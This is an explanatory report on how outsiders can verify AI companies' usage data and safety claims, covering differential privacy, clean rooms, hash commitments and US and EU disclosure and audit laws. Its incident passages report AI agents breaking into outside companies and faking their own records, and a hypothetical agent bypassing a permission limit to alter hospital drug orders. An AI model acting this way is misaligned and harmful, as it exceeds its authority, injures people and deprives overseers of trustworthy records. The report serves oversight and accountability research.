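Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee that doesn't depend on guessing what an attacker will try. The analyst adds random noise to the results so that they would look much the same with or without any one conversation. In Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, a Google team applied this to chatbot logs. An analysis *M* satisfies the definition if, for any two sets of conversations *x* and *x′* that differ by a single conversation, and any possible set of results *E*,

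Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *E*] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one conversation can change the probability of any result, and a smaller ε means more privacy. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for failure, which is zero in the table below. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular conversation is in the data. The table shows how sure they could become after seeing the results, and how much noise a standard method adds to a single count.

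| ε | Largest change in probability | A 50% suspicion could rise to | Noise in one count, 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.04 times | 51% | Within 75 |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% | Within 3 |
| 4 | 55 times | 98% | Less than 1 |

For a group of 25 conversations, an ε of 1 would usually give a figure between 22 and 28. This is much more useful than omitting the group, which a minimum group size of 50 would require. But every additional question weakens the protection. If 100 questions share a total ε of 1, each gets 0.01 and the noise grows to about 300 in either direction. That would hide the group of 25 but hardly affect a count of 100,000.

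Describing what people talk about is harder than counting. Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified copy of Clio on public chats. Urania's summaries covered 72% of the topics at the weakest privacy setting they tested, using about 3,700 clusters, but only 8% at the strongest, using about 300. A model that judged the summaries often chose Urania's, so a reader could find the results clear without realizing how much was missing. Liu and colleagues suspect that the method may systematically drop some kinds of conversation, but they could not tell which.

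Urania's privacy guarantee also applies to each conversation separately, and many people have dozens. For someone with 20 conversations in the data, an ε of 1 per conversation becomes an ε of 20 for the person, which guarantees almost no privacy.

Google's staff have since used the method on real traffic. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, analyzed 2.1 million Gemini conversations about making and editing images, with a total ε of at most 0.04. Random sampling helped keep ε this low, because an attacker can't be sure that a given conversation was in the sample. For example, if a company analyzes a random 1% of its conversations with an ε of 1.6, the overall ε is about 0.04. The team could still rank the artists whom users most often asked Gemini to imitate (Rembrandt came first), but the noise prevented precise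 comparisons on some measures, such as the length and wording of prompts.

The method also weakened the attack in *CLIOPATRA*. Even with an ε of 25, a very weak formal guarantee, the attack did no better than guessing. Peter Kairouz of Google, who helped run the attack, also helped write Urania, so he had some interest in the outcome, but the result is what the theory predicts.

Anthropic's pilot did not use differential privacy. The privacy consultant who blogs as Ted argues that companies don't always need to use it but should explain why they think a provable method is unnecessary. Ted suggested that Clio might not need it, partly because Anthropic probably wasn't sharing the data publicly. That reason doesn't apply to the pilot, because anyone can download its results.

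### Secure rooms

Researchers can also send their programs to the data. Nicholas describes data clean rooms, which are secure, monitored systems where outsiders can analyze records without taking them away. For example, a researcher studying painkillers might write a program that finds questions from people with high blood pressure and counts how often the model recommends ibuprofen. She would test it on invented chats, then send it to the clean room. If it found 412 recommendations in 9,800 conversations, someone would check that those numbers didn't identify anyone before releasing them.

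The study of ChatGPT by OpenAI and Harvard did something like this for its data on users' jobs and backgrounds.

A supervised reading room could solve the pilot's labeling problem, but a strict clean room would not, because it never shows the researcher any raw text. If an approved researcher read 300 random conversations and agreed with every label, the error rate would probably be below 1%. Exposing those conversations to one outsider bound by a confidentiality agreement seems a small loss of privacy for learning whether the other 249,700 are labeled correctly. A company could reduce that loss further by asking users for permission, although those who consent may have less sensitive chats.

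### Checking that the sample is complete

The methods described so far protect users' privacy from researchers. Researchers also need to know that the company gave them every conversation it was supposed to, unaltered. Anthropic's privacy rules don't address this. Anthropic drew the samples itself, and its account of the pilot describes no way for the groups to check them. There is no sign that it left anything out, but the groups could not have detected an omission.

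One remedy is to let an outsider choose the sample. The company first finalizes a numbered list of all the conversations in a given period, and the outsider then picks numbers at random. If the company has since lost or deleted 1% of the conversations on the list, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one missing conversation.

The publishers in the Times case had selected conversations for their sample, so they could object when OpenAI allegedly replaced some of them, though they couldn't read the originals.

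A company could also swap a conversation for a more flattering version and keep the same number. A cryptographic commitment prevents this. It relies on a hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single letter of the text. A workable scheme might go like this:

1. Each day, the company adds a secret random number to every conversation and computes a hash of the two together. The random number stops outsiders from guessing short messages and testing their guesses.
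2. It combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. It publishes that hash, which is only 64 characters long.
3. Months later, an outsider picks conversations at random.
4. In a secure room, an auditor recomputes the hashes of a few hundred of them. For a list of 10 million conversations, the auditor needs only 24 other hashes to connect each one to the published hash.

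The published hash reveals nothing about the conversations and takes very little computation to produce. But the hash proves only that the records haven't changed since the company made them. If the company left a conversation out of the records at the start, every later check would still succeed.

An outsider needs a second source to detect whether a company has left conversations out of the records it shares. When METR investigated OpenAI's agents, it took random messages the agents had sent and looked for the matching transcripts. For a chatbot, volunteers could check whether their own chats were on the company's list. If 1% of all chats were missing at random, 300 volunteers with one chat each would have a 95% chance of finding a gap. If the company left out only conversations that ended badly, volunteers could find the gap only if some of them had had such conversations.

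Deleted chats are also hard to audit. When a user erases a conversation, the company should erase it too, but the hash stays on the list with no matching conversation. An auditor can't tell whether the user or the company wanted it deleted. The company could publish the number of deletions each day, which would expose a sudden jump but not the removal of a few conversations embarrassing to the company among thousands of ordinary deletions.

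Finally, the auditor has to know that the company ran the agreed questions on the agreed conversations. The simplest check is to repeat part of the analysis in the secure room. A mathematical proof can also show that a program ran correctly on committed data, but producing one takes far more computing than running the program.

Letting an outsider choose the sample would take little effort, and Anthropic could do it in its next round without showing anyone more text. Commitments would be most useful when a company might later want to change the record, such as after an accident or when it expects a lawsuit.

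### What became of the 2024 proposals

When Nicholas wrote in August 2024, no major AI company was known to have shared usage data with outside researchers, and ChatGPT was the only main chatbot that let users download their chats. Nicholas's report proposed data donations from users, better company reports, and direct access for researchers. Companies have since tried parts of all three.

| Proposal in 2024 | What has happened since |
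|---|---|
| Companies build tools for donating chats to researchers | Researchers still gather most donations themselves, as the AI Observatory did |
| Companies report how people use their products, including for high-risk purposes such as medical advice | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft publish usage studies, but mostly choose the subjects themselves |
| Companies run queries for researchers | Anthropic did so for three groups |
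| Companies try clean rooms | OpenAI's study with Harvard used a similar system for data on users' backgrounds |
| Companies try differential privacy | Google's staff used it for their own study |
| Companies can't veto research that harms their brand | Anthropic accepted this in its contracts, but kept the right to remove some material |
| Neutral third parties help approve researchers and projects | Anthropic chose its partners and approved their studies |

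The last proposal is important because a company that can't veto a study's findings can still refuse to work with the researchers most likely to produce unwelcome ones. Nicholas thought companies should be able to turn away bad actors and projects that would violate users' privacy, but under public rules. Anthropic now has a form for researchers to request access, but it hasn't promised to expand the program, which it found slow and expensive to run.

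## What the law makes companies disclose

Most new AI laws require a developer to publish its plans for preventing catastrophes and to report certain incidents in its own words. They seldom let anyone compare that account with the developer's logs. The European Union's AI Act goes further by letting its regulator demand more information and run its own tests on a model. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, but its officials will be entitled only to a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

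| Law | What a company must record or report | Who measures it | Who receives it | How soon | Who can inspect the source data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Safety framework, risk summaries, critical safety incidents | Developer | The public; incident reports go to the state emergency office | 15 days for incidents | Nobody, under this law |
| California SB 243, in force | Referrals of users to crisis services | Company offering a companion chatbot | State Office of Suicide Prevention | Yearly, from July 2027 | Nobody, under this law |
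| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Developer | The public; incident reports go to a new state office | 72 hours for incidents | Nobody, though the office can add reporting rules |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | Developer, then an auditor it hires | The public; incident reports go to the emergency agency and attorney general | 72 hours for incidents; 30 days for the audit report | The auditor |
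| EU AI Act and code of practice | Model tests, documentation, serious incidents | Developer; the AI Office can also test models | AI Office | 2 to 15 days for incidents, under the code | AI Office, within limits |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Existing data held by very large platforms | Approved researchers | Approved researchers | Set for each request | Approved researchers |

### What California counts as an incident

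California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. There are four kinds:

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights, or steals or changes them, and this leads to death or injury.
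- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model and somebody dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

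OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face. At a state hearing on August 10, an official from the emergency office said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. METR reported 16 days later that some of the agents had faked parts of their own records, which arguably brings the incident closer to the fourth kind. But the developer is the first to judge whether an incident must be reported, and without a report, the office has little to check that judgment against.

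Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks California should have adopted his tougher 2024 bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

An incident report can be very brief. It includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The public can't obtain it through a records request. The emergency office won't start publishing yearly summaries, which will omit names, until January 2027, so there are no official figures yet on how many reports developers have filed.

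The deadline also depends on when the developer discovers the incident. After OpenAI's announcement in July, Anthropic checked its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. Nobody had detected the break-ins at the time, as *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) points out. Even if the break-ins had met California's definition, the 15 days would have started only when Anthropic discovered them.

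In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour reporting period starts once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it can't delay reporting until its lawyers reach a final view. But neither state specifies how often developers must search their logs, so a developer can still say it didn't know about an incident because it hadn't looked.

### What lawmakers took out

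An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits starting in 2030. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the delay was meant to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require audits. According to another analysis for the California Legislature, late amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed public disclosure of risk assessments for internally used models. Developers now send the state confidential summaries of those assessments.

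New York's bill changed in much the same way. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the original bill required an outside review of each developer's safety plan and let the attorney general read the unredacted version. On March 27, 2026, the governor signed a final version without either provision. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the final version as closer to California's law, with differences such as the shorter deadline.

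In both states, lawmakers removed provisions that would have let the government rely less on what companies tell it. This fits regulatory capture but doesn't prove it, because a real shortage of qualified auditors could also explain the removals.

*An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) keeps one promising power, which lets the new office require more reporting, including information that emerges after an incident. The office could use this power to demand a full account of the cause. In May, a state senator introduced a bill to restore outside verification, and the bill went to committee (Smith Moses, 2026).

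### The first enforcement in California

SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own published framework. Outsiders can look for violations by comparing what a company promised with what it published, without seeing private records. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its Astra models without risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Only the attorney general can seek a penalty. The rule also gives companies a reason to promise less, because they must follow whatever framework they publish.

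Four days after that report, CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described a governor's order reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, was already investigating the Hugging Face attack. By early October his office had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena for details of its models' security and risks (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

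Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, accusing it of stonewalling the state's investigations (Johnson 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). He also called the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blamed poor security (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). These are allegations, but the dispute shows how little SB 53, the state's incident-reporting law, gives investigators on its own, because the state had to subpoena information that the law had not produced.

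*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends the law as a way to generate evidence while AI changes too fast for detailed rules. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims. So far the law relies much more on trusting companies than on checking their claims, and the report itself says California must ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

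Michael Chen, who co-wrote the report, now advises the emergency office that receives SB 53 reports. In August he called on X for a "third-party deep dive" into OpenAI's findings about misalignment in training. SB 53 gives his office no power to order one. Another co-author has since joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI, which shows how small the pool of experts is.

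### Counting crisis referrals

California's SB 243 deals with ordinary users of companion chatbots rather than catastrophes. These chatbots can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The law excludes bots used only for customer service, so it probably wouldn't cover the pharmacy's chatbot.

Companies must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027 they must also report how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous year. The state will publish the data. Companies will therefore have to count these referrals, which is an improvement on SB 53.

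The number of referrals is a poor measure of how many people a chatbot failed to help. For example, two companies would both report 1,000 referrals if one company's chatbot gave a referral in 80% of 1,250 conversations with users in danger and the other's did so in 10% of 10,000 such conversations.

A high referral count can come from a conversation that went badly. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. A useful report would also estimate how many users needed a referral and didn't get one, and an outsider would be able to check a sample. SB 243 requires neither. It does let injured users sue, and a court could then order a company to produce its logs.

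### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act has two relevant sets of duties. One applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They must monitor these systems after release and report serious incidents to national authorities. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027 or later. They don't cover most general chatbots.

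The other set of rules applies to the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". Since August 2025, their developers have had to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. One person's death or serious harm to one person's health counts as a serious incident, even without a loss of control. So does a violation of fundamental rights, serious damage to property or the environment, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

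The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. Under Article 91, it can request the developer's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model if that information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can use outside experts and ask for access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code.

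A developer that refuses to supply information, or supplies misleading information, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

The AI Office could use these powers to adopt something like the FDA's method for drug trials. If it were investigating harmful medical advice, it could define "harmful" itself before a developer counted the cases. But Article 92 is about access to models and doesn't mention conversation logs. The developer would probably still run the search, and the AI Office would need staff who could tell whether the developer had run it properly.

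A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet the Act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Under the code, developers should give qualified outside evaluators adequate access and submit a first incident report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

### One injury under two laws

Suppose that in 2027 a developer's AI agent orders medicines for a hospital group in New York and Dublin. The agent gets around a limit on its permissions and changes drug orders at both hospitals, and a patient in each is seriously injured. The developer learns of this on March 1. Its monitoring has already found 40 earlier attempts to get around the same limit, and two employees raised concerns about them in February.

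| | New York | EU, if the developer signed the code |
|---|---|---|
| First report due | March 4 | March 16, or earlier if the incident also falls in a more urgent category |
| Basic content | Date, why the incident qualifies, short statement | Harm, chain of events, the model's role, the developer's response |
| Later reports | Optional corrections or additions | Updates at least every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |
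| Cause | No separate analysis | Root-cause analysis |
| The 40 earlier attempts | Not required | Required, as a related pattern |
| The employees' concerns | Not required | Not specifically required, but the AI Office could ask |
| Full logs | Stay with the developer | Stay with the developer unless the AI Office obtains them |

The developer would report to New York first, and one sentence about an unauthorized change to drug orders might satisfy the state's requirement for a statement. The AI Office would get a much better explanation, also written by the developer. If the developer had never searched for earlier attempts, it would not know of any pattern to report.

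If the woman with high blood pressure went to hospital after taking bad advice from the pharmacy's chatbot, her case would probably not appear in any of the American incident reports, because it would involve no loss of control and no catastrophe. In the EU her injury might count as a serious incident, but the developer would have to learn about it before reporting it. If the pharmacy had a zero-retention contract, the developer might have no log of the conversation, and the pharmacy would have little reason to tell the developer about the injury.

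### Whether researchers can use Article 40

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request non-public data from very large online platforms and search engines. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests and study systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to minors or public health. A national regulator approves the researchers, so the company can't choose them as Anthropic did in its pilot. The company can ask for changes to a request to protect security or trade secrets, but it must propose another way to provide the data.

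This right reduces reliance on companies more directly than an incident report does, because researchers can analyze the data themselves. However, it applies only to services the Commission has designated as very large, meaning they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025. That is enough for the Commission to designate the service, but Article 40 doesn't apply until it does. By late 2025, the Commission was considering designating ChatGPT. If a designation covered only search, researchers might still have no right to access the conversations in which people ask for advice or comfort.

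Article 40 applies more easily to chatbots inside designated platforms. X is designated, so the article can cover what its chatbot Grok does there. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. The pharmacy's chatbot has far too few users to be designated, even if the model behind it serves hundreds of millions of people elsewhere.

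### What an Illinois auditor will see

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its procedures work.

The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted version and send it to the state.

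This resembles METR's work at Anthropic, where an outsider saw the evidence and readers saw only part of it. Unlike that work, which depended on an invitation, the Illinois audit is mandatory. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterward. The attorney general could try to obtain the unredacted report in an investigation, but the law itself entitles officials only to the redacted copy.

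The audit is also limited to checking whether a developer followed the law's rules on safety frameworks, public reports and truthful statements about catastrophic risk. It doesn't directly cover the duty to report incidents, which is in a separate section. The developer writes its own safety framework. If the developer promises to run one weak test before each release, the auditor can confirm that it ran the test and recommend better compliance procedures, but the law doesn't give the auditor power to demand a stronger test.

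Illinois may not keep this system for long. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that developers could instead comply with designated federal rules if those rules were at least roughly equivalent to the state's, including on audits.

### Levels of assurance and AVERI's pilot

SB 315 doesn't specify how thorough an audit must be beyond general professional standards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels. Unlike the access levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed for evaluators, these describe how much confidence an audit can justify:

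- AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems. The auditor has limited access and relies heavily on what the company provides.
- AAL-2 gives the auditor more non-public information and a broader view of the company, and is the paper's near-term goal for leading developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are longer-term goals, designed to give increasing protection against a company that tries to deceive its auditor. At AAL-4, verification would be continuous.

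The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), led by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, tested one way to make deeper access safer. An evaluator who uses a company's API has to send it the test questions, which the company could then use in training. Companies, for their part, almost never hand over the weights. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes how AVERI and Google handled this in the summer of 2026:

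1. They agreed on the software that would run the test.
2. Google provided a secure enclave, a protected computing environment that keeps data encrypted in memory. The hardware produced a signed record of the software loaded there.
3. The weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the questions entered the enclave in encrypted form. The questions came from an unused part of a safety test.
4. The model answered them, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.
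5. AVERI gave Google a confidential report.

The pilot hid the questions from Google and the model weights from AVERI. It went well beyond a 2024 demonstration that used the old, tiny model GPT-2 and five rows of test data. But AVERI couldn't inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services signed and verified the record of what was running. The pilot's model was also small enough to run on a single chip, so the method still needs testing on the largest models.

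The pilot showed that an outsider could test a model without revealing the questions, but nobody published a safety score, so the public did not learn how the model had performed. An enclave solves a confidentiality problem between two parties, but what everyone else gets to know still has to be settled by law or contract.

Running a model in an enclave takes less than 5% more computing than running it normally, according to Nvidia's measurements of the type of chip used. The main expense was people's time on legal agreements and code review. Full audits will cost much more, but the laws mostly exempt smaller companies from them. If an audit cost $5 million, that would be 1% of revenue for a developer at the $500 million minimum and 0.025% for one with $20 billion. The shortage of qualified people seems a more serious obstacle than cost.

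Apollo Research wants outside auditors to examine training runs as well as finished models, because bad behavior might appear partway through training and be hidden by the end. The auditors would also review how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo argues that this needn't delay a release, because auditors could work during training. But such audits would expose valuable trade secrets, and no US state requires them.

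### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Illinois bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee can't depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year. An auditor that earns $2 million a year from one developer could lose $20 million over a decade if the developer finds it too strict and replaces it.

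AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives, but accepts free use of models from several of these companies, including Google DeepMind. Brundage has suggested that the industry could pay into a common fund, or that companies could "pay but not select" their auditors.

Pollution audits in Gujarat, India, provide good evidence for this kind of reform. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested a system in which auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. AI audits involve more judgment than measuring pollution, so the effect may be smaller, and repeat checks would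 be harder.

A bipartisan bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would create licensed organizations to judge whether developers' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks acceptably low. Freedman and Hadfield support it partly because it would create a market for verification. They cite Boeing as an example of a company that can't approve its own safety, but the FAA delegated much of that work to Boeing's employees. A market could attract more experts, but if developers chose their own verifiers, those verifiers might compete by being lenient. Assigning verifiers randomly would remove that incentive, but it wouldn't give them access to more data.
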